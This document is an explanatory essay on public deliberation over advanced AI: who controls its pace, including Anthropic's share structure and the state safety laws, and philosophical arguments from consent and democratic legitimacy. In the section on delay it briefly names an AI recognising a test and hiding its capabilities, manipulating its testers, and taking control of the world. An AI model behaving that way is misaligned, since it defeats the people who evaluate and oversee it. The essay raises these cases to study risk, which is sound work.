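# Public deliberation over the pace and stakes of advanced AI development

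## Who decides how fast advanced AI is built

Public deliberation over advanced AI concerns who should decide whether to build AI systems that match or surpass human abilities, how quickly, and on what terms. A few companies and the governments of the United States and China now make most of these decisions. The people who run those companies describe the stakes in extreme terms. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

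### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any cognitive task at least as well as a typical human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No agreed test marks the point at which a system becomes either. Politicians also use "superintelligence" loosely, so an American official who praises it may only mean ordinary AI, such as chatbots. President Trump insists on saying "super intelligence" where others say "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

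An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category would include a future in which everyone survives but people can never again direct their own affairs.

A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds the most capable AI models. The best-known American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

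Pace means how fast the most capable models improve and reach users, including whether development pauses. OpenAI postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 over safety concerns, according to The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026). Such a delay changes when the public gets a model but may not slow improvement, because the developer can still use the model internally to build the next one. Internal use matters more as AI does more of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

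Public deliberation is an informed exchange of reasons among citizens or their representatives before a collective choice. An opinion poll does not qualify, since respondents answer alone and need not hear the other side. Deliberating also differs from deciding, because a legislature may vote afterward or a minister may hear the participants' conclusions and not follow them.

### Four decisions

Arguments about who should decide on AI tend to bundle four decisions together:

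- whether to build superintelligence at all
- how fast to proceed
- under what safeguards
- how to share the gains

A person can answer any one of these questions without settling the rest. Someone may want superintelligence but prefer that it take fifty years to build. Someone else may oppose it and still want today's chatbots to improve quickly. A government can require audits without limiting the speed of development. And people can receive a generous share of the profits without having any say over the risks developers took to earn them.

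So far, companies have made the choice to pursue superintelligence. The founders of DeepMind (now part of Google) and OpenAI adopted AGI as their goal when they set up their companies, in 2010 and 2015 respectively, and investors backed them. The decision is also made in stages, as developers train a model, see what it can do, and train a stronger one. If that sequence ends in superintelligence, the decision to build it will have consisted of many decisions about the next model, so whoever controls the pace also has much of the control over whether superintelligence is built.

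Companies and governments share the decision on safeguards, though companies do most of the drafting. Legislatures' control is strongest over the financial gains from AI, because they can tax profits and spend the revenue. Even there, companies and their founders make some of the choices first, including decisions about large gifts. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, and that each of its seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

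### How control works at one company

Anthropic is a useful example of who decides the pace of AI development, partly because it had to describe its control structure to investors in detail. Its founders also designed that structure with the public interest in mind, so if outsiders have little say over the pace at Anthropic, they are unlikely to have more at a conventional company.

The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Voting power depends on the class of share:

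| Share class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | A claim on profits, with no general vote |
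| E | Employees | Votes on certain specified protections |

Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, uses the final prospectus to work out who chooses Anthropic's board. The trust fills four of the seven seats. The general vote fills the other three, and the founders' single share decides that vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the split in Class A votes, which is the only way ordinary shareholders could affect a result. Otherwise, Anthropic tells Class A holders, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

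The trust comes closest to representing everyone else. It has five seats, one of which was empty at the time of Anthropic's filing. The four trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's board picked the original trustees in 2023. Sitting trustees now choose their successors, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. No voter or public body takes part. The trustees also do not set the pace of development. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors, who supervise the executives who decide what to train and when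 to release it.

The pace at Anthropic is a management decision under board supervision. On the day the company's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, compared AI's help with research to a car that can suddenly do 200 miles an hour instead of 60. He said the company had chosen to drive at about 90 and use the surplus for safety. ABC News reported that he also promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The promise may be entirely sincere, but Amodei and his colleagues judge what counts as confidence, and they could choose a faster pace at any time without asking anyone outside the company.

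Investors influence the pace mostly through money. After the November 2026 share sale, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, both in non-voting shares. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale, but it has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. A company with commitments this large needs the revenue that better models bring, and a long pause would be very expensive. Several suppliers also hold contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing. Zinner notes that holding these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

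In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic gives one of the clearer explanations of why the public is missing from these decisions. It argues that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge it for harm. Anthropic expects AI to create such uncompensated effects on an unprecedented scale, up to "fundamental threats to humanity". Its remedy is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Together with the founders' share, this arrangement shields managers from shareholders who want them to hurry, but also equally from citizens who want them to slow down.

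Founder control is common in the technology industry. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta. The frontier developers are unusual in how much their leaders say depends on decisions made under this kind of control.

### What governments decide

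The US federal government has the power to regulate the pace of AI development and has declined to use it. On 29 September 2026, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that he said would outdo the industrial revolution. The same day, he signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to read the results. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement and described Congress as at an impasse over legislation. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. A law containing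 only those steps would regulate safeguards but not the speed of development.

Most federal expertise on AI is in the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff have been reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This arrangement raises doubts about how independent the center's technical advice can be.

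Three states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but must report incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

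None of these duties requires a developer to get permission before training a stronger model or limits how capable the model may be. The developer writes its own framework, including the conditions, if any, under which it would stop. A company that files its reports promptly and passes its audits can therefore go as fast as it likes. The laws may still affect the pace indirectly, because audits take time and a public record of incidents gives legislators evidence to act on.

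China's government controls the release of AI systems more tightly. Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, companies must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion. The rules exempt developers who don't offer their systems to the public in China, so these rules too leave the training of stronger models largely unrestricted. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China a world leader in the field by 2030. Party and state officials could order a halt to development, but Chinese citizens have no election in which to ask for one.

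The US government also affects how fast AI is built abroad. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Officials have defended the policy as protecting national security and an American lead, and it does not slow American developers.

### How the question became public in 2023

Specialists had argued for years about the pace and stakes of advanced AI development. The debate reached a wider public in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, in mid-March.

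Within days the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had drafted an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable, but did not explain how, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. They wrote that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The request was narrower than many people assumed. It concerned only the very small number of developers able to train such models, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* explains that it did not cover all AI research or products already on the market.

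The letter's signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Decoder also found three researchers among them from DeepMind, one of the laboratories that would have had to stop. The organisers' list now shows 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were fake, and several researchers whose work the letter cited disagreed with it.

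No laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own frontier developer, xAI, that July. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian that he had never expected it to stop the companies, because competition had become too intense. The signatories said that unelected leaders should not decide and that governments should step in if necessary, but they described no process through which the public might take part. Later proposals have had to supply one.

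Ian Hogarth put the democratic complaint more fully in an essay for the Financial Times that April. He had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and had signed the pause letter. After a researcher told him at a dinner that AGI was possible "from now onwards", he went home and thought about his four-year-old. It felt deeply wrong to him that a few private firms could make decisions that affect everyone alive "without democratic oversight". He wrote that investment in AGI companies had grown from $23 million for one start-up in 2012 to a cumulative $20 billion across at least eight organisations by 2023, while fewer than 100 people at the main laboratories worked on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

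According to Longreads' summary of the essay, Hogarth asked companies to spend more on that research, cooperate instead of competing and accept government oversight. He also suggested that governments confine attempts to build what he called "God-like AI" to a single, highly secure facility. In June 2023 the British government appointed him to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which grew into a state institute for testing frontier models. His complaint had a limited effect. Britain gained public officials who could examine the models, but the companies still decided when to build the next one.

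On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a statement one sentence long. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", it began, and it went on to compare the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google in order to speak freely. The more striking names were the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had put his name to the pause letter. The brevity helps to explain the difference, since the sentence contained no request to stop, no deadline and no view on who should decide. A chief executive could sign it and carry on with the next training run. (The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, did demand a prohibition.)

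Governments responded faster than they usually do. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security. In November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there acknowledging that frontier models could cause "catastrophic" harm. The signatories agreed to study the risks together but did not limit the pace of development.

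## The argument from consent

The laboratories whose heads signed the 2023 statement on extinction went on training stronger models. Several writers have objected that developers are gambling with the lives of people they never asked. Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. Building advanced AI exposes everyone to a real risk of death or permanent loss.
2. Exposing people to such a risk requires their consent, or a justification they could accept.
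3. People have not consented.
4. Nobody has given them such a justification.
5. So it is wrong to build advanced AI in the way companies now build it.

Someone who accepts the conclusion can oppose a permanent ban and want superintelligence later, once people have agreed to it or developers have made it much safer.

### Two thought experiments

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members. The taxi nears a canal bridge just as the bridge starts to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks, "Shall we try and jump it?" A successful jump would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

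Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5. Like the taxi driver, Altman had to weigh a benefit against the chance of a disaster, in his case an AI both able and inclined to take control of the world. Häggström sees three differences between the two men and thinks that each calls for more restraint from Altman: nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are eight billion lives instead of four, and Altman, unlike the taxi driver, did not ask for consent.

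The story is persuasive in large part because the jump saves only five minutes. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, a 1% risk might be well worth taking, and people who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases believe that humanity is in roughly that position. The driver should still ask the passengers first, because a larger benefit makes the jump easier to justify but doesn't weaken the case for consulting them.

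OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. That alone does not show that Altman acted responsibly, because a driver can be reckless and still arrive safely. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Three physicists had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but their report still described further work as "highly desirable". The people who went ahead with the test did not know, as physicists do now, that ignition was impossible. Still, the argument should probably not be applied to a single release. Few people thought that GPT-5 itself carried anything like a 1% risk of extinction, and the taxi story fits the whole effort to build superintelligence better than it fits any one product.

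Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, tells a story that does not depend on an estimate of the risk. In Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres imagines a neighbour called Tom, an amateur chemist who runs experiments in his apartment. Tom explains that his latest experiment might help cure cancer. If it fails, he calculates, there is a reasonable chance of an explosion that levels the apartment complex. Torres thinks briefly and calls the police, who search the apartment, confiscate the equipment and take Tom in for questioning.

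Tom may be lying or deluded. Torres is sceptical that AGI would kill everyone, and recalls earlier scientists who announced world-ending technologies that came to nothing. But Torres thinks it is enough that Tom believes in the danger and carries on. In the same essay, a driver tells his passenger that he has attached a bomb to the car and that it might go off if they hit a pothole. The passenger should demand to get out, whether or not the bomb is real.

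This argument works better as a case for blame than as a reason to stop someone. A man who runs an experiment he thinks may kill his neighbours is reckless even if his chemicals turn out to be harmless. But if he were only mixing vinegar and baking soda, the police would let him keep his equipment. Calling the police makes sense mainly because he knows more chemistry than his neighbours do, so his fear is some evidence of danger. AI developers' warnings are evidence in the same way, so the case for stopping them still depends on how likely the danger is.

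The physicist Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he allows that humanity may one day choose to build AI that is more than a tool, but wants that choice "made deliberately by humanity as a whole", after scientists have learned how to do it safely. In October 2025, he said in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, complains that six people are deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent".

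Neither man explains in these passages what would count as humanity agreeing. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Aguirre's institute organised, would keep the prohibition in place until there is "strong public buy-in". This condition is demanding, but far weaker than the consent a surgeon needs from a patient.

### How large the risk would have to be

Häggström argues that we should take the danger seriously because machines far more capable than people are possible and may arrive soon. He warns that they may pursue other goals at our expense unless developers manage to give them goals that fit human welfare. He considers the timing the part of his argument most open to reasonable dispute.

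Company leaders have also given estimates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2023 that there was a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which is broader than everyone dying. Elon Musk has put the chance of everyone dying at 20%, and Demis Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero", according to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. Torres, who also wrote that essay, asks what would happen if the head of a fertiliser company in Toronto announced that a new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would presumably rush to stop the company.

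All of these figures are guesses, with no past cases to check them against. The consent argument can hold even if the probability is much lower. Suppose there is a 1% chance that advanced AI kills all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. This number is an average over possible outcomes, here a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does.

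Safety regulators tolerate far less. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets numerical targets for accidents at each nuclear site, which appear in ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024):

| Risk from accidents at one site | Broadly acceptable below | Unacceptable above |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given person off the site | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
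| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |

These targets are policy guidance for inspectors and do not legally bind operators. Still, when a plant exceeds an upper limit, ONR considers shutting it down. Between the two levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

How a 1% chance of extinction compares with these limits depends on the period over which people face it. If the whole risk fell in one year, it would be 100 times the upper limit for an individual and 1,000 times the limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be 10 times the individual limit and 100 times the accident limit. It would fall to the individual limit only if it were spread over a century, and it would still be 10 times the accident limit. The accident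 limit is also the same whether an accident kills 100 people or everyone.

The comparison shows that AI developers would fail a test that power stations have to pass, but not that the test suits a technology that might also prevent a great many deaths. A country can get electricity without nuclear plants, but it may not be able to get a cure for ageing without AI. The burden of proof carries over more easily. A nuclear operator has to analyse its own risks and defend the analysis to an inspector. Aguirre similarly asks anyone building autonomous AI to estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate.

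Expected deaths become a less reliable guide when the probability is tiny. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not treat that as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to strange results in other cases, such as Pascal's wager. This objection is weak at 1%, since people buy insurance and refuse operations over risks of that size.

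Some people would accept more risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2% because AI might save humanity from the many other threats it faces. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each model in turn. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The risks are probably not independent, since each uneventful release is some evidence that the next similar one will be safe too. But developers keep releasing stronger models, and a safe record with weaker ones may be little evidence that the stronger ones are safe.

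### When one person may put another at risk

The premise that risk requires consent is too broad, because a rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid nearly everything. Drivers, for example, slightly endanger pedestrians without asking them. Häggström points out that even crossing a street carries some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War.

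The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, argued in 2006 that informed consent does not transfer from medicine, where each patient can refuse and go home, to projects that affect a whole population. Giving every person a veto would let one holdout stop any road or power station. Without vetoes, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it, so the procedure is not informed consent. Young children cannot give informed consent, and neither can future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing.

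Häggström accepts this and asks for collective, democratic consent instead, which raises the separate question of what a majority may decide for everyone else. For individuals, the argument depends mostly on the other half of the premise, a justification they could accept. Philosophers have given several accounts of what makes imposing a risk acceptable.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, an American philosopher of individual rights, held that nobody may violate another person's rights without consent. He saw that this leaves it unclear what to do about actions that only might violate them. One solution is to permit risky activities as long as those who carry them out compensate anyone they harm. Nozick pointed out that no payment can make up for some injuries, and that some activities frighten large numbers of people who never come to harm and so would get no compensation.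 He concluded that a community may prohibit such activities, but that it then owes compensation to people the prohibition puts at a disadvantage, such as a person with epilepsy who may not drive.

Developers cannot defend themselves by promising to compensate people for any harm, because an AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Nozick's reasoning is also awkward for the developers' critics, because it implies that governments that halted superintelligence might owe something to seriously ill people who had hoped for a cure, such as much more money for medical research by other means.

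Hansson's own answer, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), relies on fair exchange. He presumes that each of us has a right not to be put at risk by others, but he makes an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving more or less meets this condition, because drivers endanger one another about equally, traffic law and insurance limit the damage, and even people who never drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

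The exchange in advanced AI is much more one-sided. Almost nobody exposes Altman or Amodei to a comparable danger, so any fairness would have to come from the benefits. Developers promise very large benefits, but no arrangement guarantees a person in Malawi a share of them. That person would face the same risk of extinction as an Anthropic shareholder, who stands to share in the profits. By Hansson's criterion, developers and governments could make the exchange fairer through a binding scheme to spread the gains, though this would not reduce the risk.

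Contractualists judge an action by whether it can be justified to each person it affects, and they reject adding up harms. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. On this view, whether an act is wrong depends on the complaint each individual could make, so the total of 80 million expected deaths has no special standing.

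Contractualists disagree about when to assess those complaints. Some assess them after the event, when a person killed in a rare accident has a complaint about their death. This again threatens to forbid driving, since someone is bound to die on the roads. Others, including Johann Frick in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), assess them beforehand, based on each person's prospects. At that point a pedestrian faces only a small risk and gains a good deal from living in a society with cars.

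People's prospects with superintelligence vary a great deal. A healthy 20-year-old who faces a 1% risk of dying soon could reasonably object to any principle that lets developers hurry, if a slower route would give her nearly the same benefits with less danger. An 85-year-old with heart failure might just as reasonably object to a long delay. Contractualism cannot settle their dispute without an estimate of how much a delay would reduce the danger. It does give the 20-year-old a strong complaint against haste whose only purpose is to beat a competitor.

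The premise therefore holds in a limited form. People may impose small, mutual risks on one another without asking, and everyday life depends on this. The risk from superintelligence, as its builders describe it, is neither small nor mutual, so they need either the consent of the people they put at risk or a very good justification for going ahead without it.

### Whether using AI amounts to consent

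One reply is that people have already consented by using the products. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up. Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, answered this claim in 2024.

Samuel first questions the quality of the consent. Consent normally means informed consent, and much of the public knows little about the downsides of these systems. Her example is their energy use, which has led Google and Microsoft to retreat from their climate pledges. People may also use a technology because they fear falling behind at work without it. Samuel writes that she would not be on X if her job as a journalist did not seem to require it.

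Pressure and partial knowledge do not always invalidate consent. People accept jobs and mortgages under both, and we usually hold them to their agreements. Many chatbot users also know roughly what they are getting and like it.

Samuel's other, stronger point is that even if using an AI system counts as consent to that system, it does not count as consent to building AGI. She contrasts AGI with narrow AI made for a particular task, such as translating text or predicting protein shapes, and observes that people can welcome narrow AI without wanting AGI. This line has become harder to draw, because today's chatbots are general-purpose systems and developers build their successors from the same research. But her argument needs only a distinction between a product and the project of building its successors, since customers can help pay for that project without agreeing to bear its risks.

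Consent also requires that refusing make a difference, as it does when a patient turns down an operation. Someone who deletes ChatGPT loses a useful tool but faces the same risk from superintelligence as before, and so do people who have never used a chatbot. Signing up therefore cannot count as consent to that risk.

Altman once seemed to accept that people outside OpenAI should have a say. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that the company was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. Truthdig reports that OpenAI never did this.

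### Whether the deaths from delay justify the risk

Developers could meet the demand for a justification by showing that the risk is tiny, but Häggström doubts that their safety tests can show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter after release. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Even running the model to test it is dangerous if it is good enough at manipulating people. These are reasons to distrust tests that find no danger, though tests can still reveal a danger in time. Developers also argue that a less careful rival would build the technology anyway, which depends on whether anyone can choose the pace of development.

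The more ambitious justification is that people will also die if we wait. Its best-known advocate is Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a great deal to persuade people that AI might cause human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient, who may die on the table but will die of the disease without it. He argues that critics are wrong to compare it to Russian roulette.

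About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by just under 16 months would result in about 80 million more deaths, equal to the expected number of deaths from a 1% chance of extinction. On this simple count, a delay of that length is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least one percentage point.

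Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy whenever

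(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest worthwhile risk would fall to 33%.

Launching now or never is an artificial choice, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In the simplest version, the answer depends on the yearly death rate before launch (m₀), the much lower death rate after a successful launch (m₁), and the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (r). The best moment to launch comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

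(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. With Bostrom's death rates, the best delay is eight months, and developers would launch while the risk is still nearly 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. If the risk starts at 1%, developers should launch at once, unless safety work can eliminate about nine-tenths of it within a year.

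The eight-month figure depends heavily on the assumed death rate. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom has to assume that 2.5% of people die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 0.8%, because most people alive are not old. With the lower rate in the same formula, the best delay for a 20% risk rises from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less after accounting for the aging of the present population. Bostrom's more detailed models include other factors, such as people's preference for earlier benefits, and mostly give delays of months or a few years. They also use the 2.5% rate, so they too probably overstate the harm of a short wait.

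Bostrom also acknowledges that he counts only people who are already alive, leaving out future generations who would never exist if humanity died out. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more. Bostrom recognises that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. When he allows for this caution, the best delays become longer. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before releasing it widely, when researchers can study the actual system. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

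Aguirre agrees that a slower path to cures is "a real cost", but still thinks waiting is better, because people can build superintelligence later but cannot undo an extinction, and "almost everyone" will still enjoy the benefits if it comes late. The claim about "almost everyone" is true of humanity over the centuries, but not of the people who would die in the meantime, about 620 million in ten years at present rates. Those are the people Bostrom has in mind.

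Bostrom therefore has a serious reply to anyone who treats delay as harmless. But his reply does not settle whether what developers now do is justified, because an average life expectancy can hide who gains and who loses. He notes that his probability of doom could equally stand for the fraction of humanity that dies at launch. By that arithmetic, a 96% chance that everyone dies is no worse than a plan certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would think the survivors could justify that plan to the dead. He also finds that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable. If he is right, no single date is best for everybody, and choosing one means favouring some people's lives over others'.

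His own analogy also supports asking for people's consent. A surgeon who believes that an operation offers the best odds still needs the patient's agreement, and a competent patient may refuse for reasons the surgeon finds foolish. Building superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion patients at once, when some want the operation and others do not. Those who want it can fairly complain that nobody asked them about waiting either. But in medicine, the two complaints do not usually carry equal weight. Regulators hold back new drugs until trials show that they are reasonably safe, even though some patients die waiting. When regulators let a dying patient try an unproven drug early, only that patient takes the risk.

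In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would say well below 1% or think the question mad. Bostrom might answer that they have misjudged their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism, and he does not favour paternalism that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing them all. Because requiring unanimous agreement would amount to a ban, he asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

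## The argument from democratic legitimacy

Häggström's "solid majority" is a looser standard than individual consent. If a voter opposes a new motorway and her side loses, the motorway is built anyway, and most people think she has no right to block construction. She had the same vote as everyone else, could argue her case beforehand, and can try to elect a different government next time. Democratic authorisation, meaning a decision by a body answerable to the people it binds, can therefore permit things that some of those people never agreed to.

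Democratic legitimacy is easier to achieve than consent because it gives nobody a veto. The argument from legitimacy also applies more broadly because it does not depend on AI being dangerous. Even if developers proved that superintelligence could not kill anyone, people could still object that a handful of executives had remade their work and their politics without asking them.

### A greenlight before guardrails

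Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal worked on AI and democracy policy in the Biden White House. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. AGI is not inevitable. People are choosing to build it.
2. It could change economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention.
3. In a democracy the people are sovereign, and citizens govern together as equals, at least through representatives.
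4. At present, a few people at a few companies are making the choice.
5. A company's board cannot adequately represent everyone whose life AGI would change, however public-spirited the company's design.
6. So the public should decide whether it wants AGI at all.

Lazar and Pascal call this decision a democratic "greenlight" and argue that public debate has covered only "guardrails", the rules that limit AI's harms. Deciding to build a road is a greenlight, and setting its speed limit is a guardrail. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois contain only guardrails.

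For the first step, Lazar and Pascal point to human cloning, which governments managed to stop. The example offers limited support, because cloned babies promised little profit and no military advantage, so governments gave up little by banning cloning. Whether they could also stop AI is a separate question, but the argument depends on their having some control over it, since a vote on something nobody can influence would be pointless.

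The second step needs more support than Lazar and Pascal give it. Cars, the contraceptive pill and the internet changed nearly everyone's life, and no electorate voted on whether to invent them. Few people consider that a failure of democracy. One difference is that AGI's builders are openly trying to bring about the transformation, whereas the engineers who connected the first computer networks had little idea what would follow. A more important difference is that societies could watch what cars did and then pass laws about them, but they may not be able to correct mistakes with AGI after the fact.

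Lazar and Pascal wrote when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, and they thought existing systems were still far from AGI. They wanted an early decision because developers expected to build AGI within two to five years, which would be between 2026 and 2029.

Even if the public approved of building AGI, Lazar and Pascal doubt that private companies could do so democratically. Companies could invite the public to contribute, but they would still choose the questions. Once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, they argue, financial interests will determine its agenda whatever its legal structure. They cite OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to reinstate him within days. They propose a publicly funded developer to work alongside the private ones, on a scale at least ten times that of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme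 that gives researchers access to computing power. Such a developer would answer to voters, but it would also add a competitor and could well speed up the race to build AGI.

### What touches all

Under Roman law, guardians who shared responsibility for a ward all had to approve any decision that affected them all. Medieval lawyers generalized this into the maxim that what touches all should be approved by all. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) explains that democratic theorists have taken up the idea in recent decades because it expresses a basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Its modern form is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

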